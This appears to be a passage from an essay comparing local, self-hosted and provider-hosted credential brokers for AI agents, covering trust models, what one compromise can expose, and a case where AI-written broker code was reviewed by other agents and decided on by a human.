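| | Local broker | Self-hosted broker | Provider's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's own computer | On the company's servers | On the provider's servers |
| Who the user must trust | The operating system and anyone with administrator rights | The company's administrators and the broker's developers | The provider's staff, its software and its separation of customers |
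| What one compromise can expose | One person's secrets | The secrets of all the company's agents | The secrets of many companies |

CapSeal, a local broker, limits each break-in to one person's secrets, but only the operating system separates it from the agent, which runs on the same computer. Hartman writes that a single-machine setup has the same trust model as a large one, which seems too generous. In the draft's minimal version, one process both delivers credentials and reads the store, and an administrator of the machine could take over every part at once, including the log.

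When a company hosts its own broker, its security team controls updates, keys and network rules, but it also has to maintain the software. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how TRM Labs adapted Infisical's open-source broker, Agent Vault, to work with secrets stored in HashiCorp Vault. Bhinder warns that a bug in a broker can leak a key, attach the wrong secret or make the broker fail open. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new code, and Bhinder made it demonstrate each important change with a real copy of Vault. Other AI agents then reviewed the code, assuming it was wrong.

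The reviewers found that the broker never checked its own login token at startup, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. They also found a database conflict that would have stopped the broker from starting. Bhinder made the final decisions. The process is sensible, though the post reports no outside security test. The demonstration copies a secret from Vault into Agent Vault, so the company apparently has a second store to protect.

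A provider can afford specialists and hardware that a small company can't, but its customers have to take much of its security on trust. Even Corvic's test of its own vault didn't cover tenant separation or administrator access. Hartman adds that customers may need their credentials to stay in a particular country, which requires a broker there.

Customers can still limit the damage from a provider's compromise by keeping their long-lived keys in their own service and giving the provider only short-lived tokens. If the provider reports a break-in, the customer can stop issuing tokens immediately, without waiting for the provider to work out what the attacker took.
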